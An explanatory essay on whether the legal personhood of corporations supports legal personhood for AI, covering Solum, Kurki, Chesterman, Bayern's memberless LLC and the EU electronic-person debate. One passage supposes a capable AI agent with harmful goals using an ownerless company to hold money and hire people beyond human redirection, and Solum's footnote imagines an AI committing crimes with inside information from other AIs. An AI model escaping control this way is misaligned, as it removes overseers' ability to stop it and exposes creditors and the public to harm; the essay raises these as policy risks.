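# The corporate personhood analogy in arguments for AI legal personhood

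## How the argument from corporations to AI works

Corporations are not human beings, yet they own property, sign contracts and appear in court under their own names because the law counts them as persons. Many writers infer from this that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could or should be legal persons too. Boyle (2024), in *Is AI on Its Way to Gaining Rights?*, starts from the premise that society already has artificial people with legal personality, namely corporations.

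Willick compared computers with corporations and other latecomers to legal personhood in two papers, from 1983 and 1985, which Novelli, Floridi and Sartor cite in *AI as Legal Persons*. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", and a 2026 draft bill in Delaware deals with companies that an AI manages. An electronic person would hold rights and duties itself. In an AI-run company, the AI makes the decisions but the company is the legal person, so the company can own a warehouse without the AI owning anything.

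### What a legal person is

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. A human being is a natural person and has this status from birth. Any other legal person is a juristic person. Business corporations, cities and foundations are juristic persons, and in a few places so are less usual things, such as a temple in India or a river in New Zealand. As Solum pointed out in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), legal personhood and moral rights do not entail each other. For example, a US corporation's constitutional right to free speech does not imply that it has a moral right to be heard.

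Legal persons do not all have the same rights. A corporation, acting through its administrators, can make contracts and sue, but it cannot marry. A child is a person but needs a guardian to bring a lawsuit. The United States gives corporations broad rights. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court affirmed their freedom of speech in 2010 and extended religious freedom to privately held corporations in 2014. Even there, corporations have no right against self-incrimination, as Chesterman observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020).

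Legal personhood is valuable to a business because it lets the company own a building, borrow money, sue and be sued, and continue to exist when its owners sell their shares or die. The company's property is also separate from its owners' property, so the company and its owners each have their own creditors. Lawyers call this asset partitioning. Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, illustrates the separation with Mary, who founds a one-person company called Mary Inc. If Mary signs a contract in her own name and it goes badly, she can lose her house, but if Mary Inc. signs it, the other side can normally collect only from the company. Mary is protected by limited liability, under which owners can lose what they put into a company but do not owe its debts.

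The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, gives the usual history. Early companies had no separate legal existence and their owners faced unlimited liability, so a company rarely had more than a handful of owners and struggled to pay for large ventures. Legal personhood and limited liability removed both obstacles. Limited liability has an exception called veil piercing, in which a court makes the owners pay the company's debts, usually because they abused the company form, for example to commit fraud.

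### Three theories of the corporation

Lawyers have never agreed on what a corporation is, and the main answers have different consequences for AI.

One theory holds that the corporation is a creation of the state. The US Supreme Court described it in 1819 as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". If this theory is right, a legislature could also make AI systems legal persons, and the only question is whether it has a good reason to do so.

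Another theory treats the corporation as a group of people. Its members could in principle negotiate limited liability and every other term with each outsider separately, but the corporate form achieves the same result more efficiently. Chesterman considers this theory the least applicable to AI because an AI system has no members.

According to the real-entity theory, a corporation exists and acts before any legislature recognises it, and its actions may not be traceable to its members. On this view, an entity can deserve recognition, and an AI that acted independently enough might deserve it too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* recounts that the philosopher John Dewey rejected the search for a "real entity" in 1926. The theory has always had more support among sociologists than among judges. In practice the state still decides whom to recognise, even if the theory is right about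 what corporations are.

### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the corporate analogy runs roughly like this:

1. A corporation is a legal person.
2. A corporation is not a human being and has no body or consciousness of its own.
3. So a thing need not be human, or conscious, to be a legal person.
4. Legislatures gave corporations the status because it served human purposes.
5. AI systems are not human either, and giving them the status would serve purposes of a similar kind.
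6. So AI systems could, or should, be legal persons.

The phrase "could, or should" makes step 6 ambiguous. A writer who reaches it may mean that the law *could* make an AI a person, that doing so would be *useful*, or that an AI is *owed* personhood. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and the fact that corporations are persons supports only the first. Steps 1 to 3 are enough to establish that claim, since they show that a legal person need not be human, which hardly anyone in the literature disputes.

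Whether AI personhood would be useful depends on the second half of step 5, which is a claim about AI and needs evidence about AI. The most common argument for it appeals to the responsibility gap, the claimed situation in which an autonomous system causes harm and the law cannot fairly hold any human liable, because nobody wrote, foresaw or controlled the system's decision. On this view, legal personhood would at least let the victim sue the AI. Chesterman thinks writers often overstate such gaps. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, a law review article, predicts instead that AI managers with legal personhood would create more economic value, though it would limit them to private firms that are not corporations. Either argument might succeed, but the history of the joint-stock company gives them little support, because it shows that personhood was useful for pooling investors' money, and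 an AI system is not a pool of investors.

The corporate precedent does not help the claim that AI is owed personhood, and may even hurt it. When legislatures gave corporations personhood, their reason was not that corporations had earned it or would suffer without it. Anyone who thinks an AI deserves personhood has to argue from what the AI is like, which makes animals the closer comparison. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) identifies corporations and intelligent animals as the two lines of legal authority from which a lawyer might argue for AI personhood. Arguments for animal personhood have not fared well so far. New York courts accepted that captive chimpanzees were intelligent but refused to treat them as persons.

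### Solum's trustee

Lawrence Solum's 1992 article is the starting point for most later work. In its first half, which is about usefulness, Solum imagines an AI that applies to be a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit, following instructions from whoever set up the trust.

Solum imagines an AI becoming a trustee in stages. At first a human trustee uses a program to place investments, pay the beneficiaries and file tax returns. Then the program becomes a better investor than people, and those who set up trusts start ordering the trustee to follow its advice, so that one human can nominally run thousands of trusts. Finally someone names the program itself as trustee, to save the human trustee's fee or avoid the risk of embezzlement. US trust law already accepts corporations and government bodies as trustees, so a trustee need not be human. Solum does not think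 this settles whether a court should allow a program to be one, because corporations have human directors.

One objection is that a program could not be held responsible as a trustee. A trustee who invests carelessly must compensate the trust, and a program has no money. Solum replies that the program could be insured, perhaps for less than a human. Punishment is a harder problem, since nobody can jail a program. If the purpose of punishment is deterrence, Solum argues, a program that cannot steal does not need deterring. He admits in a footnote that this reply fails for a more capable AI that might commit crimes on its own initiative, for instance by obtaining inside information from other AIs. He finds the question even less clear if the purpose is to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve or to teach the public a lesson, but he adds that corporations raise the same problem and are still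 convicted of crimes.

The other objection is that an AI would lack the judgment a trustee needs. Suppose a trust instructs its trustee to buy Imperial Russian bonds, and then there is a revolution. A human would stop buying, but Solum imagines the program continuing because of the low prices. A trustee must also be fair between beneficiaries whose interests conflict, and must decide whether to settle lawsuits. Solum suggests drafting the trust so that such choices seldom arise, having a human take over when they do, or waiting for an AI that can handle them. He needs the third solution because trust law has no separate category of trustee for easy trusts, so an AI would have to be capable of the general job. He would not let a program serve if it left the trust unable to respond to a lawsuit.

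Solum rejects the objection that a human who stands by for emergencies is the real trustee, rather than the AI. He compares the AI to a friend who runs a family trust on the understanding that a lawyer will take over if there is litigation. If no litigation comes, nobody would say that the unknown lawyer was the trustee all along.

### The AI that claims constitutional rights

In the second half of the article, Solum imagines a far more capable AI that goes to court and claims that the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, forbids anyone to own it. He sets aside the easy argument for such rights, that they might benefit humans, and asks whether the AI should have them for its own sake.

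He takes up three objections: that an AI is not human, that it lacks something essential such as consciousness, feelings or free will, and that whoever makes a thing may own it. He dismisses the last because parents make children but do not own them. He accepts that, as far as anyone knows, only brains have produced consciousness. This creates a presumption against the AI, but evidence could overturn it. If AIs behaved in the right way, and cognitive science found that their underlying processes resembled those of the human mind, he thinks there would be very good reason to treat them as persons.

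Solum writes that corporations' constitutional rights give no positive support to the idea that AIs should have such rights, because corporations' rights may be no more than a placeholder for the rights of natural persons. If the government seizes corporate property, for example, the shareholders lose.

Later writers have oversimplified Solum's use of the corporate analogy. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, reports that he ultimately rejects it because corporations still depend on human beings' rights and property. That is accurate for his discussion of constitutional rights, but he uses the analogy in AI's favor when he discusses whether an AI could be a trustee. He argues that having an owner should not disqualify an AI, because corporations have owners and serve as trustees. In a footnote, he also softens his point about corporations having human directors, because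 an AI could have owners and programmers and the difference may therefore matter less than it seems. Novelli and colleagues also make him more negative than he was, by attributing to him the conclusion that AI's lack of moral responsibility and human-like intentionality remains a significant barrier. He predicted that a lack of "real" intentionality would make little difference once people found it useful to treat AIs as having intentions. He left the question of personhood open until such time as daily life with AI made it urgent.

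### Personhood as a bundle

Solum could use the corporate comparison for one purpose and reject it for another because personhood has parts. Visa Kurki, a legal philosopher, bases a theory on this idea. Under the orthodox definition, anything with a right or a duty is a legal person. Kurki tests this definition with an imaginary Robot Welfare Act, which bans cruelty to household robots that people believe can feel pain. If the robots matter morally, the Act gives them a right, so the definition would make them legal persons. Yet people could still buy and sell them, and the law gives animals similar protection without making them persons. Kurki concludes that personhood is a bundle of separable elements, which he calls incidents: owning property, making contracts, being answerable for wrongs, having basic protections, and not being someone else's property. An entity with enough of them is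 a legal person.

The elements of legal personhood an AI needs depend on its role. An AI that trades needs to be able to own property and make contracts. An AI that pays for the harm it causes needs legal duties and property to pay from. An AI that matters for its own sake needs protection from destruction. Kurki holds that whether an AI has any inner experience is irrelevant to trading, so long as its business partners can rely on it to keep its contracts.

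He also distinguishes two things that discussions of AI "autonomy" conflate: how separate the AI's assets and debts are from its owner's, and how far it can act without supervision. A bank's trading software may complete thousands of deals that no human looks at, but it has no separate assets, because every deal belongs to the bank. A teenager may own property that her father's creditors cannot touch and still need his approval to spend it. On this account, even a subsidiary that an AI runs alone would be an extension of the bank that owns it, because the bank could close it at any time.

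This weakens the first step of the corporate analogy. Calling a corporation a legal person means that it has some elements of the bundle, mostly the commercial ones. Someone who argues from corporations to AI therefore has to say which elements the AI should get, because a reason to let it hold a bank account doesn't also justify protecting it from being switched off. Kurki takes no position on whether AIs should be legal persons.

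### Instrumental and inherent reasons

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, divides the reasons for legal personhood into instrumental ones, which appeal to its usefulness, and inherent ones, which appeal to what the entity is. He objected in 2020 that advocates of AI personhood mix the two, because they make an instrumental argument from corporations but use examples of machines that are nearly indistinguishable from people, which appeal to inherent reasons.

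In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) finds that neither kind of argument yet justifies personhood for AI. He concludes that most legal systems could grant it, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. On the instrumental argument, he points out that software already makes binding contracts for people and companies without being a legal person. To deal with harm, he prefers traceable code, strict duties of oversight and compulsory financial security to a new legal person that developers could use to avoid responsibility. The instrumental half of his case is the stronger one, because he compares personhood with simpler ways of getting the same benefits.

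The inherent half of Chesterman's argument is weaker. He is right that fluent conversation does not prove experience. But he also asserts that consciousness does not emerge from computation, and in the same sentence that we do not understand consciousness even in ourselves. If we do not understand it, we cannot be so confident that computation does not produce it. A rebuttable presumption against AI consciousness, of the kind Solum proposed in 1992, fits the evidence better. The practical answer is the same for now, since anyone who says that a given AI is conscious must still prove it.

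If AI systems do need a legal vehicle for instrumental reasons, Chesterman would accept corporate structures created for them, provided that any limit on liability is transparent and follows the rules that already bind other companies. The legal person would then be a company, and existing law may already allow software to run such a company.

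## Companies run by software under existing law

Shawn Bayern, a law professor in Florida who first trained as a computer scientist, argues that existing law already allows software to run a company. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) describes how a person could set up a limited liability company (LLC) that must act as software directs. An LLC suits this purpose because US states let its founders settle almost everything about its management in a private contract, the operating agreement. Bayern's most disputed claim is that an LLC can continue to exist without any members, as its owners are called.

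If Bayern is right, software can do business without a new legal status for AI. A legislature that wanted to make AI systems legal persons would have to decide which ones qualify and how intelligent or independent they must be. His technique avoids those questions because an LLC is already a legal person, whatever its operating agreement contains.

### The vending-machine company

One of Bayern's examples is software that runs a network of vending machines. When a machine is empty, the program has someone restock it, verifies that the work is complete and pays them in bitcoin. It needs no bank account, because anyone with the right cryptographic key can spend bitcoin. The program would behave like a business but legally own nothing. It could not rent a site for a machine in its own name, or sue a supplier who took the money and delivered nothing.

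An LLC supplies what is missing. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps, which a founder called Ana might follow like this:

1. Ana registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the vending software determines.
3. She transfers the machines, the computer that runs the software and the rights in its code to the LLC.
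4. She leaves the company, which now has no members.

The result is a zero-member LLC. It owns the machines and can open a bank account. When the software orders 500 cans of lemonade, the company owes the supplier for them. Ana has no more say in the company's business than any other outsider. The company must still obey the law, and suppliers can sue it, regulators can restrict it and the state can dissolve it.

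Bayern suggests that some people would give a business away like this for the technical challenge, and that customers might help pay for it because a business with no owners to enrich could charge less. He compares it to a nonprofit that needs very little supervision. The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen had already imagined an ownerless company in 1986, a corporation that bought back all its own shares.

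### How an agreement gives legal effect to an algorithm

In *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, an essay first published in 2015, Bayern calls agreements "isomorphic with algorithms", meaning that an enforceable agreement can attach legal consequences to any observable state of a process. For example, a lease can tie the rent to a published inflation figure. An operating agreement can go much further and provide that whenever the software logs an order, the company has placed that order. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri, Grant and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that a company's governing documents can adopt the states or actions of any physical system as the company's own acts.

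The main technical requirement is that a court can verify what the system did. The software does not need to be intelligent, and a rule that orders 100 cans whenever stock falls below 20 would be enough. Bayern's other examples include a broker for online storage and a program that holds money in escrow. He says in Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021) that even the simplest software can have a role, and that his ideas do not depend on blockchains or any other technology.

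Simple software would struggle with a lawsuit, because a defendant who fails to respond can lose by default. Bayern proposes that the founder put a lawyer on retainer from the start, with power only to defend the company. The software would then run the business, but a human would make the decisions in court.

Another legal scholar, Lauren Scholz, has argued that contracts that defer to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts and that the founder can make the agreement as precise as necessary. This seems right for the vending machines but is less obvious for a modern AI agent, because nobody could list all its possible actions in advance. Even so, a log can record exactly what the agent did, and that may be enough for the agreement.

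### When the last member leaves

Critics attack the step in which Ana leaves. Many states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Short gaps can arise in ordinary life, as in Bayern's hypothetical family company, where the last surviving parent dies and the children have 30 days to decide whether to become members.

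Bayern argues that the founder can change the 90-day rule, because it is not among the rules that the Act says an operating agreement cannot override. In 2014 he conceded that the omission might be an oversight. By 2019 he could cite an official comment on the revised Act, according to which an operating agreement can change every ground for dissolution except those under which a court or state agency dissolves the company. The comment is good evidence for his reading, at least in states that follow the Act, and it suggests that Ana could remove the deadline.

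The lawyer Matthew Scherer has made the most detailed case against Bayern. By Bayern's account, Scherer relies heavily on definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that a company without members is no longer an LLC. Bayern answers that the definition applies unless the context requires otherwise, and that another section of the statute describes situations in which an LLC survives losing its last member. Other states are more permissive. Virginia, for example, lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for finding one. The model act also allows "shelf" companies, which lawyers register in advance and keep until a client needs one.

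Bayern is more convincing than Scherer on definitions, but the shelf companies support his case less. A shelf company has no members only until an owner takes it over, and it does nothing before then. A legislature that tolerates such companies has not necessarily approved a business that trades for decades without an owner. Bayern acknowledges the difference, but points out that most of Scherer's objections would rule out both kinds of company.

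He also points out that a dissolved company continues to exist until it settles its affairs, which can take years, and that an algorithm could direct that process too. This is of little use to Ana, who wants the company to keep selling lemonade, because a dissolved company is closing down.

### Whether a court would accept it

Scherer also believes that courts would find the result absurd. Bayern responds with a hypothetical in which a robot directs an LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors discover that a robot directs the company and sue. Bayern argues that it would be strange for a court to return the house to the seller and let the seller keep the money too, and that it is unclear what wrong the neighbors have suffered. He adds that lawyers once regarded single-owner companies as a dubious loophole, but such companies are now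 common.

The story helps Bayern's argument because nobody in it has lost anything. The first real case might involve unpaid suppliers or defrauded customers, which would give a judge a strong reason to look for a human behind the company. Bayern says the law should deal with such abuse directly rather than deny that the company exists. He leaves open whether software control would make fraud harder to police, given that fraud requires human intent. His distinction between abuse and validity is reasonable in legal principle, but a judge may not maintain it when creditors are unpaid. Bayern cites no decision upholding a permanently memberless LLC, so his view of what courts would do is a prediction.

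He therefore offers alternatives that do not depend on the last member leaving. In one, Ana forms two LLCs, puts software in charge of both, makes each a member of the other and then leaves. Each company is then the other's only member, so the 90-day rule never applies. Under corporate statutes, shares held in this circular way cannot be voted, but LLC statutes typically have no such restriction.

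The other alternative keeps human members but makes them powerless. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum to join an LLC whose agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. The organizer also pays 20 of them to promise always to vote no, so a proposal can never get more than 980 votes. In a simpler version, four people who support the project agree to interfere with the software only if all four consent, and promise one another not to interfere.

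The version with nominal members would be the hardest to challenge, since it consists of ordinary voting rules and contracts. But the four supporters would still own the company, and they could take back control if they all changed their minds. Bayern's fallback argument is that a founder could name a false member, since states do not normally see operating agreements. This shows that a ban would be hard to enforce, but it does not show that the arrangement is lawful.

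### Why one permissive state matters

Bayern does not have to persuade every state's courts, because US courts generally settle disputes about a company's internal governance under the law of the state where it was formed. If Virginia allowed Ana's company to exist without members, the company could sell lemonade in New York even if New York would not have let her form it there. New York might require the company to register before doing business, but registration would not ordinarily change the rules about its members.

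Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, sees a danger in what Bayern presents as a practical advantage. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argues that competition between states for company registrations increases the danger. A state that banned software-controlled companies would risk losing registrations to a state that allowed them, and the companies could still operate in both. Bayern quotes LoPucki's warning that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the premises of his argument, but leaves the benefits and dangers of such companies for another time.

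The risk depends on the software. An LLC would not make a program that restocks vending machines dangerous, but it would let a capable AI agent with harmful goals hold money and hire people through a company that no human could redirect. The agent might manage much of this anyway through a false member or a careless human owner, so banning zero-member LLCs would remove only one of its options. But LoPucki's point about competition applies even to a modest regulation. Bayern observes that legislatures could repeal the statutes he relies on, though by his own reasoning a single state that kept its law could defeat the repeal. An effective rule would probably have to come from Congress.

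Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Bayern cites a Vermont law that lets certain LLCs arrange their governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology", meaning a shared record that many computers maintain together. He thinks it shows that lawmakers want to encourage new kinds of organization, even ones that leave human managers with less discretion. The law is weaker support for companies without owners, since its wording also covers a company whose human members use a blockchain to vote. Bayern's CV (2026) lists a 2026 article on the subject in the journal *Laws*, "Autonomous Organizations and the Decline of Anthropocentric Law".

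### AI as a manager

A company can have human owners and still leave its decisions to an AI, which raises fewer legal difficulties than having no owners. How much it can leave to the AI depends on the type of company. *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* points out that the Model Business Corporation Act, which many states follow, requires a board of directors to consist of one or more natural persons, so an AI cannot sit on the board. Shareholders can agree to run a corporation in unusual ways, but they cannot agree to have no shareholders, and a sole shareholder could probably cancel such an agreement at any time.

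Agency law, which governs when one person can act for another, is another obstacle. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, a computer program cannot be anyone's agent and is only an instrument of the person who uses it. Bayern's technique works around this by having the operating agreement treat the vending software's orders as the company's own acts. The orders then bind the company even though the software lacks a human manager's authority to sign contracts.

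Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who wrote about AI and business law in *Science* in 2023, are more hopeful than LoPucki about how an AI-run LLC would behave. In an article reproduced on Jotup's *Series LLC* page, they argue that an AI required to keep the company properly insured would have an incentive to understand and obey the law. Businesses commonly require their partners to carry liability insurance, so an uninsured company would struggle to trade. They also suggest building separate AI systems to help organizations follow the law. The insurance argument is plausible for an AI that plans ahead and acts to keep the company running. It is weaker for an AI that needs the company only briefly, and it doesn't apply to Ana's vending software, which would have no incentives and would only follow the rules she had programmed.

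More recent proposals keep human owners. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib call for an "A-corp", a corporation that humans own and AIs run. Its founders would have to disclose who ultimately owns it, and a public record would show any change of ownership. The government would also issue each A-corp a digital key, so that people dealing with an AI agent could check which company it belonged to. Bayern's approach, by contrast, needs no new legislation and lets the founder leave. Arbel and his co-authors report that on May 29, 2026 Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. Each company would have to state in its charter that it is automated and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. They criticize the bill for not requiring companies to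 disclose their owners.

### Whether such a company exists

Bayern's 2014 and 2019 essays document no company that operates without a human owner. The vending network and the robot's house are hypothetical, and in 2019 he still expected some legal questions to stay unanswered until people could see these structures in practice. Brensing (2026), who favors structured cooperation between humans and AI systems, describes a pilot using EU limited companies as still under development.

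The lack of a known example is only weak evidence that none exists. A founder does not have to publish the operating agreement or announce that the last member has left, so a zero-member LLC could look like any other small company from the outside. Proving that one existed would require the agreement and evidence that no human or other company still held a membership. Showing that an AI agent filled in the registration forms would prove much less, because the company might still belong to whoever set the agent to work.

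### What the software gains

Bayern calls the result a "very close surrogate for legal personhood". In his 2021 book *Autonomous Organizations*, he accepts that a robot cannot formally buy a house. The title would be in the company's name. If a supplier cheated the vending business, the company would be the one to sue, and if someone deleted the software, the company would still own the machines and the money in the bank.

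The software would be part of the company's property, because Ana transfers the rights in the code along with the machines. Häusermann's *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, a response from the perspective of Swiss law, likewise describes Bayern's arrangement as an LLC that owns the autonomous system. Kurki's bundle includes not being someone else's property, so the vending software lacks that element. The company is the legal person, and the software that makes its decisions has no more legal status than the machines.

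## Electronic persons and the people behind a corporation

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017, raised the possibility that a robot might itself become a legal person. It asked the European Commission to propose rules on liability for robots. The resolution made no law, because in the EU the Commission drafts legislation and Parliament can only request it. An official Parliament summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives the vote as 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, though other accounts give 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions.

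### What Parliament asked for

In paragraph 59, members called on the Commission to examine "all possible legal solutions" and listed six. The last, 59(f), was to create a special legal status for robots eventually. It would make the most advanced autonomous machines, if no others, electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply whenever a robot made autonomous decisions or dealt with third parties independently.

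The other five options concerned money. Producers or owners could be required to insure their robots, as drivers insure cars. A compensation fund could cover damage that insurance did not. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users could get limited liability if they paid into a fund or jointly took out insurance. Parliament also asked whether to create one fund for all robots or one for each category. Finally, it suggested a public register where anyone dealing with a robot could look up its fund, the contributors and any cap on liability for property damage.

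The fund, the liability cap and the register would together provide much of what a company provides, including a pool of money for victims and protection for the people who pay into it. None of them requires the robot to be a person, so the case for 59(f) had to rest on something more, such as robots owning property or signing contracts in their own names.

Parliament's definition of a smart robot included "at least a minor physical support". This would cover a self-driving car but not a program that trades shares or answers questions. Much of the later argument about AI personhood, however, concerns software. In paragraph 56, members wrote that for the time being responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

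### Where the comparison with companies came from

The resolution compares robots with cars when it discusses insurance, but it does not compare them with companies. Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member in charge of the report behind it, had come closer in her first draft. *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016) asked whether robots should count as natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects. Members dropped that list before the final vote. The explanatory statement in the committee version of January 2017, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, does not compare robots with companies either.

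Delvaux made the comparison herself in an interview that month. In the European Parliament's French text, *Mady Delvaux : « Un cadre légal en matière de robotique est nécessaire »* (2017), she says that a limited electronic personality, at least for compensation, would follow the principle that already applies to companies. In the English version, EU Reporter's *Rise of the #robots*, she adds that it is "not for tomorrow".

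Commentators soon took up the idea. The World Economic Forum's *At what point should an intelligent machine be considered a ‘person’?* (2017) suggested that a sufficiently sophisticated robot could own assets, pay taxes and sue independently of its creators, much as a corporation can. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) attributed the comparison to the report itself.

The mistake matters because Parliament's stated reason for considering electronic personhood was the responsibility gap. Members argued that the ordinary rules would fail once robots made autonomous decisions, since nobody could identify who had to pay. Delvaux mentioned companies to explain what the new status might look like. Showing that robots are unlike companies therefore does not answer Parliament's worry about victims.

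### The supporters' case

Delcker (2018) reported in *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* that supporters of the idea, including some manufacturers, wanted to put robots on a par with corporations and denied that this would give robots human rights. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told him that holding the manufacturer or owner liable would stop working once robots were fully autonomous. She wanted the EU to give such robots a legal personality "like companies have".

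If a delivery robot that has spent a year learning its way around a city knocks down a pedestrian, the manufacturer may blame the way the owner trained it, the owner may blame a software update, and the pedestrian has to work out which of them to sue. Making the robot an electronic person with compulsory insurance would give the pedestrian a single, obvious defendant. Similarly, someone hit by a company's van can usually sue the company without finding out which manager neglected the brakes. Supporters suggested that the robot's earnings could pay for the insurance.

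This is a good argument for having one defendant with money, but a weaker one for making the robot that defendant, because a law could instead make the owner the defendant and require the owner to insure. If the owner went bankrupt, personhood would protect the robot's money from the owner's creditors. But a separate compensation fund would be just as safe from them, and Parliament had already listed one.

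### The open letter of 2018

In April 2018, 156 experts from 14 countries wrote to the Commission to oppose the idea. Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* reported 162 signatories within days, and a signatory writing on the RENFORCE Blog (2018) counted 257 by 8 June. Nathalie Nevejans, the French law professor behind the letter, told Delcker that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers".

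The signatories considered three models for a robot's legal status and rejected all of them. Under the natural person model, a robot would acquire human rights, such as rights to dignity and pay. Under the model of a legal entity such as a company, the status would imply "human persons behind the legal person to represent and direct it" (quoted in Gizmodo), and a robot has no such people. In UP' Magazine's text, they also rejected the trust model, partly because a human trustee would still have to manage the robot.

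These last two complaints are hard to reconcile. The signatories reject the company model because no human stands behind a robot, but they reject the trust model because it would require a human to do so. Perhaps they mean that giving a robot legal status achieves nothing if a human must be responsible anyway. That argument is better than the one about companies, and it does not depend on any theory of what a corporation is.

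Delvaux replied that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the question. She had also told Delcker that a robot would remain a machine with a human backing it. So both sides wanted a human behind the robot, but they disagreed about whether an electronic person would let that human escape responsibility.

### Rejection in 2019 and 2020

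The Commission's expert group on liability advised against electronic personhood in November 2019. It concluded that existing persons can generally be held responsible for the harm that autonomous systems cause, and that where they cannot, giving them new duties would work better than creating a new kind of person. In one of its examples, a hospital's surgical robot injures a patient through an unforeseeable malfunction. The hospital would have to pay if a surgeon on its staff had made a comparable mistake, so the group suggested extending the same rule to machines. That would let the patient sue the hospital and close the responsibility gap without an electronic person.

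The European Parliament gave up the idea the following October, when it adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution states that harm from AI is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems", and that AI systems do not need legal personality. It accepts that tracing a particular harm to a particular human decision might be impossible, but would still hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk.

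Baeyaert, an independent researcher on AI governance, describes these years as a retreat from electronic personhood. But the expert group and Parliament rejected it only because they considered it unnecessary for liability. Neither decided whether the signatories were right that a legal entity needs humans behind it.

### Whether corporate rights come from people

The US Supreme Court has given more than one reason for protecting corporate speech. In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), it struck down a ban on independent election spending by corporations. The majority described corporations as "associations of citizens", which suggests that the right to speak comes from the members. The majority also relied on *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), in which the Court reasoned that the value of speech to the public does not depend on who is speaking. Justice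 Scalia added in a concurrence that the First Amendment protects speech and does not mention particular kinds of speaker.

The Court was plainer in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), a case about religious freedom for privately held companies, which it decided under a federal statute, not the Constitution. Justice Alito wrote for the majority that the purpose of extending rights to corporations "is to protect the rights of these people", meaning shareholders, officers and employees. On that reasoning, a robot with nobody behind it would gain no rights from the corporate precedents. Solum made much the same point in 1992, when he suggested that corporate rights might be a placeholder for the rights of natural persons.

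These cases concern freedom of speech and religion, while the letter is about liability, so they help the signatories less than they might seem to. A company does not get its power to own a warehouse from its shareholders, since asset partitioning keeps its property separate from theirs. A claim that a company needs humans in order to own things and owe damages therefore has to be about the people who run it.

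### Companies without human owners

A foundation has no shareholders or members. It holds property for a purpose its founder chose, and a board carries out that purpose. Foundations can own businesses. Ingka Group, the largest operator of IKEA stores, belongs to a Dutch foundation, so the chain of ownership above its stores ends with an entity that nobody owns. Other subsidiaries are directly owned only by companies, but most of those chains end with human investors.

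So a legal person does not need human owners. But the signatories wrote of humans who "represent and direct" the entity, and these examples do not contradict that, because humans sit on the boards of both the foundation and its companies. The zero-member LLC would be a counterexample if a court upheld one.

Representation is the easier half to supply, because a statute could appoint someone to act for a robot, just as a guardian can sue for a child. Ecuador's constitution gives rights to nature and lets anyone enforce them. In 2011, private citizens used this power to win a case against the provincial government of Loja over a road that was damaging a watershed.

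The sound part of the letter's objection is that an electronic person needs someone to direct it. A robot can injure people, and when it does, a court needs someone who can make it stop. If the robot runs out of money, the court also needs someone else to hold to account, because a robot cannot be imprisoned and its apology would be worth little. A river needs no one to direct it, since it does not sign contracts or drive through a city. This is why pointing to rivers and temples does little for the case for electronic persons.

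Even when there are humans behind an entity, its creditors may not be able to hold them liable. The International Tin Council, an organization of governments that traded in tin to influence its price, became insolvent after the price collapsed in the 1980s. Its creditors sued the member states, which had directed the Council. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that the creditors had contracted with the Council and not with the states, and it found no rule that made the states liable for the Council's debts.

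The United Nations has the opposite problem. It has money, and the International Court of Justice confirmed in its early years that it could bring claims against states, but people with claims against the UN still have no reliable procedure for bringing them. Both organizations were new kinds of legal person whose founders gave them powers without settling how outsiders could hold them to account. A legislature that created electronic persons in general terms could easily repeat the mistake.

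### Whether an owner or developer could fill the role

Delvaux's idea of a robot with "a human backing it" suggests an obvious reply to the letter. The law could make the delivery robot's owner its director, with a duty to insure it, answer lawsuits on its behalf and take it off the road when a court says so. The electronic person would then have a human to represent and direct it, as the signatories require.

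An electronic person would also look very much like a one-person company. Kurki's Mary could already put the robot into Mary Inc., which would own it, insure it and appear in court. Making the robot a person as well would add little for the pedestrian, and it might protect Mary from claims she would face today as its owner or operator. Gizmodo raised the same worry in 2018, asking whether the makers and owners of robot persons would escape liability as company owners do.

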